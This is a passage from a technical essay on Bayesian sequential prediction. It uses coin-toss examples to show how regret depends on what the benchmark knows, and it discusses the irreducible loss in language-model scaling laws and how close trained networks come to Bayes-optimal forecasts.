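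Much of the work on sequential prediction measures regret against the best fixed forecast in hindsight, which depends on the outcomes. The informed predictor knows the coin but must forecast each toss before it lands. If both tosses land heads, the best fixed forecast is a heads probability of 1, which scores 0, while an informed predictor with the heads-heavy coin scores −0.575. If the tosses differ, the best fixed forecast is 0.5, which scores −1.386.

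Averaged over the bag, the optimal predictor's loss over two tosses is 0.835 nats higher than that of the best fixed forecast chosen in hindsight, more than three times its regret against the informed predictor. Most of this excess loss comes from luck that no knowledge of the coin could have predicted. Hindsight regret can be calculated for any sequence without a prior, so it is useful when the prior is in doubt.

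## How regret depends on what the benchmark knows

So far, the benchmark for the bag has been a predictor that knows the kind of coin. The benchmark could instead know less, such as only the result of the first toss, or more, such as the result of every toss. The agent would make the same forecasts in each case, but its regret would differ.

### Total regret as information

On each step, the optimal predictor's expected regret is the mutual information between χ and the next outcome, given the history. The chain rule of mutual information lets us add these terms. The information that a sequence carries about χ is the information in the first outcome, plus what the second outcome adds to it, and so on to the end. Therefore

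$$T \times \text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathrm{I}(\chi; Y_{t+1} \mid H_t) = \mathrm{I}(\chi; Y_1, \ldots, Y_T).$$

Jeon and Van Roy describe the agent as gaining each nat of information about the hidden quantity χ by losing a nat on a forecast that depended on it. This assumes that the agent learns about χ only from the outcomes it forecasts. If the agent could read a label on the coin, it would learn the kind of coin without losing anything.

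Mutual information is also the expected fall in the entropy of χ, and entropy cannot fall below zero. So the total regret is at most the entropy of χ, and

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{\mathrm{H}(\chi)}{T}.$$

With two equally likely kinds of coin, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. After ten tosses, the agent's total expected regret is 0.580 nats, and its remaining uncertainty about the coin averages 0.113 nats. After twenty tosses, the total regret is 0.671 nats. The total never exceeds 0.693 nats, so over 1,000 tosses the average regret is below 0.0007 nats per toss. Kumar and colleagues say that regret vanishes when this average tends to zero.

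The result of the first toss has the same entropy as the kind of coin, but when it is the learning target, the agent incurs all its regret on the first toss. That regret is 0.693, and later tosses add none because the agent has already seen the result. If the target includes both the kind of coin and the first toss, the total regret approaches 1.255. By the chain rule, adding facts to a target cannot lower the optimal predictor's regret.

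Adding facts to what the benchmark knows raises the entropy bound on regret, even when those facts are useless for forecasting. Suppose the bag holds a million coins, half of each kind, and the benchmark knows the serial number of the coin drawn. The serial number has an entropy of 13.8 nats, so the bound over 100 tosses is 0.138 nats per toss. The actual regret is still below 0.007 nats per toss, because the serial number helps a forecaster only by identifying the kind of coin.

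### Coins with any bias

The entropy bound doesn't help if the coin's probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1. Specifying such a number exactly takes infinitely many digits, so its entropy is infinite. The agent's regret is still finite, and when all biases are equally plausible we can calculate it exactly.

Under this prior, a predictor that knows the bias has an expected log-loss of exactly 0.5 nats per toss. The total expected log-loss of the optimal predictor that doesn't know the bias is the entropy of the sequence of tosses. For two tosses, the probability is 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each of the two mixed sequences. The entropy is 1.330 nats, and the predictor that knows the bias has a total expected log-loss of 1 nat, so the total regret is 0.330 nats.

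| Tosses | Total regret, two kinds of coin | Total regret, any bias | ½ ln *T* − 0.419 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.193 | −0.419 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.330 | −0.072 |
| 10 | 0.580 | 0.854 | 0.732 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 1.900 | 1.884 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 3.037 | 3.035 |

If the coin can have any bias, the total regret grows without limit, but slowly enough that the average per toss approaches zero. The average is 0.085 over ten tosses and 0.003 over 1,000.

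The regret grows roughly as half the logarithm of the number of tosses. After *T* tosses, the observed frequency of heads typically lies within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the bias. This is precise enough to distinguish roughly $\sqrt{T}$ different biases, and the logarithm of $\sqrt{T}$ is ½ ln *T*.

Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron made this precise in 1990 for models with any fixed number $k$ of parameters. *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding* quotes their formula for the total regret when the true parameters are θ:

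$$\frac{k}{2} \ln \frac{T}{2\pi e} + \frac{1}{2} \ln \det I(\theta) - \ln w(\theta).$$

The error in the formula shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. $w(\theta)$ is the prior density, so regret is higher when the prior gives little weight to the true parameters. $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the outcome probabilities change with the parameters. For a coin with bias $\theta$, it is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, and averaging the formula over all biases gives the last column of the table.

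Each parameter thus adds about ½ ln *T* to the total. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, obtain a comparable result for dependent outcomes from a source that changes over time.

The regret on one late forecast is much smaller than the average regret per forecast. Fogel and Feder (2025) report in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* that the lowest possible worst-case regret on a single forecast after *T* observations is about $(m-1)/(2T)$ when there are $m$ possible outcomes. For a coin this is $1/(2T)$, the rate at which ½ ln *T* grows, so after 100 tosses this regret on the next one is about 0.005.

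Differential entropy is a version of entropy for continuous quantities that replaces the sum with an integral over the density. Jeon and Van Roy explain that it cannot replace entropy in the bound because it can be negative and depends on the units. For a bias spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is zero, which would imply no regret, but it is 4.6 when the same bias is written as a percentage.

### Bounds from approximate knowledge

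A forecaster can forecast well with only finitely many digits of the bias. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with approximate descriptions, turns this observation into a bound. Let $\tilde\chi$ be an approximation to χ that contains no information about the outcomes beyond what χ contains. The rate, $\mathrm{I}(\chi;\tilde\chi)$, is the number of nats of information that $\tilde\chi$ contains about χ. The distortion is the extra expected log-loss per step of a predictor given $\tilde\chi$ instead of χ.

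The rate-distortion function $\mathrm{H}_\epsilon(\chi)$ is the lowest rate at which the distortion can be ε or less. Jeon and Van Roy prove that, for every ε,

$$\min\left(\frac{\mathrm{H}_\epsilon(\chi)}{T},\, \epsilon\right) \;\le\; \text{Regret}_T \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{H}_\epsilon(\chi)}{T} + \epsilon.$$

The upper bound comes from comparing the agent with a predictor that knows $\tilde\chi$. The agent's total regret against that predictor is the information the outcomes carry about $\tilde\chi$, which is at most the rate. That predictor incurs at most ε more loss per step than one that knows χ. Adding the two gives the bound.

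The proof of the lower bound uses a hypothetical second run of *T* tosses of the same coin as the approximation. The second run carries as much information about χ as the first. If that is less than $\mathrm{H}_\epsilon(\chi)$, the approximation's distortion is above ε. So even a predictor that had seen the second run in advance would have an average regret above ε, and the agent, which has not seen it, cannot do better.

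We can see the trade-off in the upper bound by dividing the possible biases into equal intervals and taking the interval that contains the true bias as the approximation.

| Number of intervals | Rate | Distortion, at most | Bound on average regret over 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.0623 | 0.0693 |
| 8 | 2.079 | 0.0057 | 0.0265 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 0.0001 | 0.0461 |

The exact average regret is 0.0190. With two intervals the approximation is too coarse, and with 100 it contains detail that the agent could not learn from 100 tosses. Over a longer run, the best number of intervals is larger, because the extra loss from learning is averaged over more tosses.

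### Parameters that hardly matter

The half-logarithm rule adds the same regret for every parameter, although some parameters have little effect on the outcomes. In 2026, *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* refined this rule for yes-or-no outcomes. In its model, the log-odds of an outcome, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, equal a weighted sum of all past inputs, each randomly +1 or −1. The predictor doesn't know the weights, but it knows that the weight on the input from $j$ steps earlier lies between $-r_j$ and $r_j$.

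The lowest achievable worst-case regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \ln\big(1 + (T-j+1)\, r_j^2\big),$$

and at least a fixed fraction of this sum if the $r_j$ have a bounded total. The number $T-j+1$ counts the rounds in which a given weight plays a part. Over 100 rounds, the weight on the most recent input adds at most 2.31 nats if it could be as large as 1, 0.35 if it could be only 0.1, and 0.005 if it could be only 0.01. Learning a tiny weight costs no more than this because a predictor could ignore it and lose almost nothing.

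The factor of ½ is exact for long runs only if almost all of the sum comes from weights large enough to estimate accurately from the outcomes. This condition fails, for instance, when $r_j$ shrinks in proportion to $1/j^2$. The predictor then has infinitely many weights to estimate, and its total regret grows like $T^{1/4}$ instead of $\log T$, though its average regret still goes to zero.

Averaging over every possible set of weights can take a lot of computation. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives a practical approximation for a related problem, in which the benchmark is the best set of weights in hindsight. The method takes time of order $B^3n^5$ at worst, where $B$ is the largest size of the weights and $n$ is the number of rounds, compared with $B^{18}n^{37}$ for an earlier method with the same regret guarantee.

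The same theory applies to much larger models. Jeon and colleagues consider text generated by a transformer (the kind of neural network used in language models) whose weights are random and unknown. They bound the average regret by roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, divided by the length of the text, up to logarithmic factors.

The benchmark's extra knowledge can also be part of a changing signal instead of a fixed set of weights. *Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction* considers an outcome that becomes more likely as a signal rises past a threshold. The benchmark sees the whole signal, and the other predictor misses a small, independent part of it. If outcomes near the threshold are noisy, halving the size of the missing part cuts the regret to about a quarter. If the signal almost determines the outcome, halving the missing part only halves the regret,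 because even a small error can put the predictor's estimate of the signal on the wrong side of the threshold.

### One coin and three benchmarks

Kumar and colleagues use a coin with unknown log-odds θ to show how much the choice of target matters. Each toss gives 1 with probability $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$ and 0 otherwise. The prior for θ is a standard normal distribution, so about two-thirds of such coins give 1 with probability between 0.27 and 0.73.

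Suppose first that the benchmark knows θ. As an approximation, take θ plus random noise with variance ε. Its rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+1/\epsilon)$, and Kumar and colleagues show that its distortion is at most ε. Choosing $\epsilon = 1/(2T)$ gives

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{\ln(1+2T) + 1}{2T},$$

which is 0.032 nats per toss for 100 tosses.

This bound is loose because it allows a loss of δ² for an error of δ in the log-odds. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* shows that the loss is at most δ²/8. With δ²/8 and noise of variance $4/T$, the bound for 100 tosses falls to 0.021. The regret itself is about 0.015 by Clarke and Barron's formula.

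If the benchmark has no information beyond the history, it makes the same forecasts as the optimal predictor. The regret is then zero from the first toss, so it doesn't indicate how quickly the agent learns or whether there is anything to learn.

A benchmark that knows every future toss gives probability 1 to each outcome and has a log-loss of zero. The optimal predictor's regret is then its entire log-loss. Kumar and colleagues conclude correctly that this regret never vanishes, but the limit they print,

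$$\mathbb{E}[\ln(1+e^{-\theta})] \approx 0.81,$$

is too high. An agent that always forecasts 0.5 has a log-loss of ln 2, or 0.693, on every toss. The optimal predictor's expected log-loss cannot be higher than that, so its regret against a perfect forecaster cannot be 0.81.

The mistake is that $\ln(1+e^{-\theta})$ is the log-loss only when the toss gives 1. If θ is −2, the toss gives 1 with probability 0.119. A predictor that knows θ loses 2.127 on a 1 and 0.127 on a 0, so its expected loss is 0.365. The printed expression instead uses 2.127 for every toss.

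The correct calculation weights the two losses by their probabilities. Writing $p$ for $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$, the limit is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p\ln(1+e^{-\theta}) + (1-p)\ln(1+e^{\theta})\big] \approx 0.60.$$

As the tosses accumulate, the optimal predictor's forecasts approach those of someone who knows θ, so its log-loss approaches the expected entropy of one toss given θ. A later example in the same paper gives a lower bound of about 0.15 on the regret, which is correct but well below the actual value.

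| What the benchmark knows | Average regret over 100 tosses | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the history | 0 | 0 |
| θ | about 0.015 | 0 |
| Every toss | about 0.61 | about 0.60 |

### What makes a target useful

Kumar and colleagues propose three tests for a learning target and its target policy:

1. Someone who knows the target can carry out the policy without much computation.
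2. The policy earns as much reward as the analyst wants.
3. An agent can learn enough about the target, in reasonable time, to do about as well as the policy.

For the logistic coin, θ passes all three tests. A short formula turns θ into a forecast, no predictor without advance knowledge of the tosses can expect to do better, and the agent's regret falls quickly. The list of all future tosses fails the third test, because the agent can't learn it from past tosses. The empty target fails the first, because its policy is the optimal predictor, which has to average over the whole posterior for θ, and the empty target provides no information that makes this average easier to compute.

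The tests can conflict. In the example of the coin with a bias anywhere between 0 and 1, the target might be only the tenth of the range in which the bias lies. A simple policy forecasts the midpoint of that tenth on every toss, and loses about 0.004 nats per toss compared with knowing the bias exactly. The agent starts out behind this policy but catches up in total expected reward after about 750 tosses, after which its regret is negative. The policy might be a good benchmark for an analyst interested in the first hundred tosses, but it would be too weak over a million.

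The analyst decides what counts as "reasonable time" and what reward is desired, so the tests cannot identify one correct target, as Kumar and colleagues accept. The tests also allow targets with useless detail. For example, the serial number of a coin from the bag passes all three, because the agent needs to learn only the part of it that affects the tosses.

Kumar and colleagues argue that in problems like detecting credit card fraud while criminals keep changing their methods, regret against a fixed target generally does not vanish if the target makes good decisions easy to compute. A description of today's methods would be useful only for a while, and the system could not learn a description of all future methods from past transactions.

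### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The split that Jeon and colleagues make between irreducible loss and regret works for any target. Other writers call the matching kinds of uncertainty aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible). The optimal predictor's total expected log-loss is

$$\mathrm{H}(Y_1,\ldots,Y_T) = \underbrace{\mathrm{I}(\chi; Y_1,\ldots,Y_T)}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{H}(Y_1,\ldots,Y_T \mid \chi)}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

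The left side does not depend on χ, so changing the target only changes how the loss is split between the two parts. The figures for two tosses from the bag are as follows.

| What the benchmark knows | Reducible | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the history | 0 | 1.355 |
| Kind of coin | 0.230 | 1.125 |
| Both tosses | 1.355 | 0 |

This makes the division look like a choice, and a variation on the bag supports that view. Suppose someone puts the coin back after every toss and draws again. If the target specifies which coin was drawn each time, the agent's regret is 0.131 on every toss and never falls. But these tosses have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin, where we would naturally say there is nothing to learn and the whole 0.693 is irreducible. No record of the tosses, however long, could be evidence for one description over the other. Kumar and colleagues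 cite earlier work warning that regret against a changing target can mislead for this sort of reason.

The division is also unclear when there are several levels of hidden quantity. Jeon and colleagues study collections of documents in which each document has its own hidden quantity and all of them share another. They split the optimal predictor's loss into a part due to not knowing the shared quantity, a part due to not knowing each document's own quantity, and an irreducible part. A benchmark given only the shared quantity would still have to learn about each document, and the loss from that learning would count as irreducible when measured against this benchmark.

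But there is a mathematical reason to think the target matters less than this suggests. If the regret per step for a target goes to zero, only the irreducible part of the loss per step remains, so that part must approach the optimal predictor's own long-run log-loss. This limit is the same for every such target. With the original bag, it is 0.562 whether the target is the kind of coin, the serial number, or the coin together with the first toss. In the long run, two targets can have different irreducible losses per step only if at least one of them contains something the agent never learns.

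Many problems also have a natural target that the agent can learn. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering the outcomes never changes its probability. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence has a hidden quantity that, once known, makes the outcomes independent draws from a single distribution. For coin tosses this is the long-run frequency of heads, which is 0.75 or 0.25 for the original bag. When someone redraws the coin after every toss, the long-run frequency is certain to be 0.5, so there is nothing to learn. The list of coins drawn contains information that the tosses could not reveal.

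This is a good reason to call 0.562 the irreducible loss for the original bag, but the figure depends on what the agent observes. If the agent could measure the coin's speed and spin at release, it might predict most results, and its long-run loss would be lower. The figure also depends on the prior, since someone certain that the coin is fair would call 0.693 irreducible.

Regret may also depend on the agent's computing power. Suppose a program generates a long string of binary digits from a secret 128-bit key. The key has an entropy of 88.7 nats, so an agent with unlimited computing power would have a total regret of at most 88.7 nats against a benchmark that knew the key. That benchmark predicts every digit, so the unlimited agent's average log-loss per digit approaches zero as the string gets longer. If the program is a secure cipher, an agent with ordinary computers cannot find the key,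 and in practice it can do no better than forecast 0.5 for each digit, with a log-loss of 0.693 nats per digit. Kumar and colleagues say that what counts as a reasonable target depends on the agent's computational limits, and this is an extreme case.

The most defensible view seems to be that the long-run division is a matter of fact once we fix the prior, the observations and the available computation, but that none of these is a property of the coin. Quantum physics may provide a division that depends on none of the three. On many interpretations, no fact about an atom's past settles when it will decay, so even a benchmark given the whole history of the universe would have some log-loss. The 0.562 for the bag is probably not unavoidable in this sense, since it is the loss that remains for someone who sees only how earlier tosses landed.

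## Comparing agents by their log reward

An agent's regret depends on what the benchmark knows, but the difference between two agents' regrets does not. Suppose two agents forecast the same outcomes. If we subtract one agent's average regret from the other's, the benchmark's expected reward appears in both and cancels:

$$\text{Regret}^{(1)}_T - \text{Regret}^{(2)}_T = \frac{\mathbb{E}[S^{(2)}_T] - \mathbb{E}[S^{(1)}_T]}{T},$$

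where $S^{(1)}_T$ and $S^{(2)}_T$ are the two agents' total log rewards over $T$ steps.

The agent with less regret therefore has the higher expected log reward, whatever χ is. The next table shows this for 100 tosses of a coin from the bag, with regret in nats per toss.

| What the benchmark knows | Agent that always says 0.5 | Optimal predictor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the history | 0.124 | 0 | 0.124 |
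| Kind of coin | 0.131 | 0.007 | 0.124 |
| Every toss | 0.693 | 0.569 | 0.124 |

The ratio between two agents' regrets depends on the benchmark. The optimal predictor has about 5% of the other agent's regret if the benchmark knows the kind of coin, and 82% if it knows every toss. A claim that one agent has "half the regret" of another therefore means little until we know what χ is. The same goes for a claim that regret vanishes, which is true of the optimal predictor in the second row and false in the third.

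For the cancellation to hold, both agents must also face the same outcomes. Suppose one agent assigns probability 0.5 to heads for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75, and another assigns 0.6 to heads for a fair coin. Their expected rewards are −0.693 and −0.714, so the first agent scores higher. But the second agent's coin is harder to predict, and its regret against a predictor who knows the coin's true probability is only 0.020, compared with 0.131 for the first. Regret is the fairer measure here because it accounts for the difficulty of each task.

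### What an agent adds to the optimal predictor's regret

The optimal predictor's regret is an expected KL divergence, and the regret of any other agent is that same quantity plus a second divergence. To prove this, we put the optimal forecast between the informed forecast and the agent's:

$$\ln \frac{P^{\chi}_t(y)}{P_t(y)} = \ln \frac{P^{\chi}_t(y)}{P^*_t(y)} + \ln \frac{P^*_t(y)}{P_t(y)}.$$

Now weight each outcome by its informed probability $P^{\chi}_t(y)$ and add up. The left side becomes $\mathrm{KL}(P^{\chi}_t\|P_t)$ and the first term on the right becomes $\mathrm{KL}(P^{\chi}_t\|P^*_t)$. The last term becomes

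$$\sum_y P^{\chi}_t(y) \ln \frac{P^*_t(y)}{P_t(y)},$$

which is not yet a KL divergence, because the weights don't match the numerator. But suppose we hold the history fixed and average over χ. The history settles both $P^*_t$ and $P_t$, so only the weights vary, and their average is $P^*_t(y)$, since the optimal forecast is the average of the informed forecasts given the history. The term then turns into $\mathrm{KL}(P^*_t\|P_t)$. Averaging over histories and steps gives

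$$\text{Regret}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P^{\chi}_t\|P^*_t)\right] + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P^*_t\|P_t)\right].$$

Only the first sum depends on χ, and only the second depends on the agent. Because the second sum is never negative, no agent has less regret than the optimal predictor. *TabMGP* (2025) credits this result to a 1975 paper by the statistician John Aitchison.

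On the second toss from the bag, the optimal predictor gives a probability of 0.625 to the side that came up first, and its regret against someone who knows the coin is 0.0992. The table shows how much other forecasts add to that regret.

| Probability that the first side comes up again | Optimal predictor's regret | Added by the agent | Agent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0992 | 0.0316 | 0.1308 |
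| 0.625 | 0.0992 | 0 | 0.0992 |
| 0.75 | 0.0992 | 0.0381 | 0.1373 |
| 0.9 | 0.0992 | 0.2678 | 0.3670 |

The first total matches the 0.1308 that an agent loses on any toss by always predicting 0.5. An agent that predicts 0.9 after a head and 0.1 after a tail has almost three times as much regret as one that ignores the first toss.

The split holds on average over the coins, but not for each individual coin. For example, after a misleading first toss, the agent that predicts 0.5 is closer to the informed forecast than the optimal predictor is. The split also requires that the agent have no information about χ beyond the history, because an agent with extra information could have less regret than the optimal predictor.

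### What data can measure

If two agents forecast the same thousand outcomes, the difference between their average log rewards estimates the difference between their regrets. We don't need to know χ, the prior or how the outcomes arose. An agent's distance from the optimal predictor is harder to measure, because we also need the optimal predictor's expected log-loss to subtract from the agent's. That loss is the entropy of the source per outcome, which we can calculate for a coin from the bag but not for rainfall or English prose.

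An agent's own score reveals little about this distance. A log-loss of 0.693 per binary digit is the best possible result if the digits come from a fair coin, but a very poor one if they come from a short program that the agent has failed to work out.

No predictor's expected log-loss can be lower than the entropy, so the expected log-loss of the best predictor built so far is an upper bound on the entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses language models this way to bound the entropy of the next token (a word or piece of a word) given a certain number of earlier ones. The bound becomes exact only with unlimited training data and a large enough model. An agent is at least as far from the optimum as it is from its best rival, but without assumptions about the source, no amount of data shows that the best rival is close to the optimum.

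Checking calibration would not help. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time, which anyone can check from past forecasts. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the context, by always stating how often each token occurs in the language as a whole. Similarly, an agent that says 0.5 for every toss from the bag is calibrated over many draws of the coin.

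Their paper also estimates the least distance between the models' average log-loss and the optimum, without knowing the entropy. They take several models that differ in, say, the random numbers used to start training, and pool the forecasts by averaging the log probabilities and rescaling. The pool has a lower log-loss than its members do on average, and the improvement depends only on how much the members disagree. The members' average log-loss must be at least that far above the optimum. The method doesn't detect errors that all the members share, such as missing a pattern that none of them can represent, so agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right.

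### The irreducible loss of language models

Research on language models has its own name for the unknown entropy. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted their log-losses with a formula now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a larger model that they then trained on the basis of the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of model parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, leaving $E$, the irreducible loss. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) gives theoretical counterparts to the two shrinking terms. It studies data from an infinitely wide neural network, where the entropy is known by construction, and bounds a smaller network's excess loss by one term that falls with the amount of data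 and another that falls with the network's width.

For real text, $E$ is an extrapolation, because nobody has trained an infinite model. Its value depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data and on the details of the fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.6934 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart, fitted the same formula and got 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their fit was poor because their software had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search for the best fit stopped too early.

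For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the difference of 0.12 changes the estimated distance from the optimum by almost a third. The original formula gives a loss of 1.92 and the corrected one gives 1.97, a difference of less than 3%. But the distance from the optimum is only the part of the loss above the irreducible loss, which is 0.23 by the original formula and 0.16 by the corrected one.

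The choice of formula matters even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to the same models of computer code. The Chinchilla formula gives a substantial irreducible loss, and an alternative called Farseer gives one close to zero. The paper calls an irreducible loss near zero plausible because most long passages of code occur only once in the data and so have only one continuation there. This doesn't convince me that the entropy of code is near zero, because another programmer might have continued the same passage differently.

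Different models give different fitted limits for the same text, so the limits can't all be the entropy of that text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) reports limits for four families of models on C4, a large collection of web pages. They range from 2.35 to 2.70 nats per token. Part of that spread arises because the models split text into tokens differently, and the family with the highest limit per token has the lowest per character. But the limits per character still range from 0.71 to 0.84 bits. The limit also depends on the kind of text. For one family, it is 0.69 bits per character on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry.

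Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made the most recent estimate, using web pages from August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them in training. Their working value is 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. That is about 0.46 bits per byte. Most characters in English text take up one byte, so this is well below the limits for C4, although the texts differ. They call uncertainty about the irreducible loss the most important limitation of their results.

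This uncertainty matters more as models improve. A model with a loss of 0.60 nats per byte is between 0.27 and 0.34 above the irreducible loss, given their range. For a model with a loss of 0.40, the excess is between 0.07 and 0.14, so we would know it only to within a factor of two. The second model is still better than the first by 0.20, whatever the irreducible loss is.

Even a correct value of $E$ would depend on what the model sees. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the irreducible loss into a part that more context would remove and a part that would remain. Larger models and more training data reduce neither part. For example, a model continuing a letter without knowing who wrote it has some loss that no amount of training can remove, but that giving it the writer's name might remove.

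### How many outcomes a comparison needs

A difference in expected reward is measurable in principle, but in practice chance can obscure it. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.75, and one agent assigns heads a probability of 0.75 while another assigns it 0.5. On each toss, the first agent's log reward is 0.405 higher than the second's if the coin lands heads and 0.693 lower if it lands tails. This difference has a mean of 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.476, more than three times the mean.

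The average difference over $n$ tosses has a standard error of $0.476/\sqrt{n}$. For the mean to be two standard errors above zero, we need

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.476}{0.131}\right)^2 \approx 53.$$

After 53 tosses, the better agent is ahead with a probability of about 97%. After ten tosses, the probability is only 78%.

Smaller differences take far more data to detect. When two forecasts are close, the variance of the difference in reward is about twice the KL divergence, so the number of tosses needed is roughly 8 divided by the divergence. If the second agent forecasts 0.7 instead of 0.5, the divergence is 0.0062, and the exact calculation gives about 1,250 tosses.

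That number assumes that the agents forecast the same tosses and that we average the difference in their rewards on each toss. This removes most of the luck, because a run of tails hurts both agents by similar amounts. If each agent forecast a separate series of tosses, the number needed would rise to about 38,000 per agent.

The standard error can mislead when the outcomes include rare events. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a thousand. One agent assigns it that probability, and another assigns it one in a million. In 500 trials there is a 61% chance that the event never happens. In that case, the overconfident agent scores better by 0.001 on every trial. The difference never varies, so its estimated standard error is zero, and the worse agent seems certain to be better. The true difference is 0.006 per trial in the other direction, and it comes entirely from the event that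 is missing from the sample.

A long series from one coin can also mislead us about an agent's expected reward under the prior. If coins can have any bias and the one we toss happens to be fair, an agent that always says 0.5 will look excellent after a million tosses. To estimate expected rewards under the prior, we need many coins as well as many tosses, and we should compute the standard error from the variation between coins. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, follow this procedure to compare neural networks with Bayesian predictors. They compute the difference in log-loss within each sequence, average over sequences with separately drawn parameters, and take the standard error across sequences.

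### Fast and slow learners

A finite number of bad forecasts does not affect the average reward over an unlimited future. The slow learner from earlier, which predicts 0.5 for 10,000 tosses and then copies the optimal predictor, therefore gets the same average reward as the optimal predictor.

Total regret distinguishes the two agents. Compared with someone who knows the coin's bias, the slow agent loses 0.1308 nats on each of the first 10,000 tosses and almost nothing afterward, for a total of about 1,308 nats. The optimal predictor's total never exceeds 0.693 nats. Both regrets use the same benchmark, which cancels when we subtract one from the other, so the gap of about 1,307 nats is also the difference between the agents' total expected rewards. We could estimate this difference without knowing χ, but a precise estimate would require many separate sequences, because each sequence shows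 an agent's learning process only once.

Kumar and colleagues mention another remedy, Blackwell optimality, which comes from the study of decision problems with discounting. A discount factor of 0.99 makes a reward on the next step worth 99% of the same reward now. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. Early losses still count under any such factor, so the slow agent is not Blackwell optimal.

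They suspect that such additions are often unnecessary, because an agent in a changing environment has to keep learning, and if it learns slowly, it keeps losing reward. A variation on the bag example supports this. Suppose someone returns the coin to the bag after every 20 tosses and draws again, and the agents know this. The optimal predictor's regret against someone who always knows the current coin is 0.671 nats per coin, or 0.034 per toss. An agent that predicts 0.5 for the first ten tosses of each coin and then predicts optimally has a regret of 1.399 per coin, or 0.070 per toss. Its long-run average reward is also lower. But if it is slow only with the first 500 coins and optimal with the rest, the two agents' long-run average rewards are equal again.

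### Trained networks and exact Bayesian predictors

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know the prior and can compute the optimal forecast, so they can directly measure how far an agent is from optimal. Several teams have done this with neural networks. They usually draw a hidden quantity, such as a coin's bias, generate a sequence from it, and train the network to predict each outcome with low log-loss, repeating this many thousands of times with a new hidden quantity each time. They don't give the network the prior or the hidden quantity. Because $P^*_t$ has the lowest expected log-loss, successful training should bring the network's forecasts close to it.

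In an early test, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, on ten prediction tasks with episodes of 20 steps. The tasks included predicting coin flips, variables with several categories, and draws from bell curves. They trained ten networks per task and measured each network's distance from the optimum by summing $\mathrm{KL}(P^*_t\|P_t)$ over the 20 steps and averaging over many episodes. This is the amount by which the network's total regret exceeds the optimal predictor's. They found the networks' behaviour virtually indistinguishable from that of the optimal predictor.

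Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used harder sources in *Learning Universal Predictors*. These sources produce binary sequences in which the next digit depends on a varying number of earlier digits, up to 24. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the optimal forecast for these sequences. The largest transformer matched the algorithm's total regret over 6,000 test sequences of 256 digits, and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences of 1,024 digits, four times as long as any in training, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

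They also trained networks on the output of randomly generated computer programs. Nobody can compute the optimal forecast for these sequences, so they used an upper limit on the optimal log-loss, based on the length of the program that generated each sequence. All the networks had a lower log-loss than this limit, but the limit is loose, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the optimum.

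*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports the exact divergence between small transformers' forecasts and the optimal forecasts on three tasks. In the first, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time, so the optimal forecast is an even split between the outputs not yet used. The divergence was 0.0008 nats. In the second, the symbols depend on a hidden state that changes at random among five possible values, and the divergence was 0.0001 nats. In the third, the network had to estimate a linear relationship from six noisy examples, and the divergence was 0.034 nats.

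The paper describes its divergence with the network's forecast first, while extra log-loss is the divergence with the optimal forecast first, so these figures are not exactly extra log-loss. The two orders give nearly the same value when the forecasts are close, but not where the optimal forecast gives an output zero probability. In the pairing task, the divergence as the paper describes it would be infinite if the network gave any probability to an output already used.

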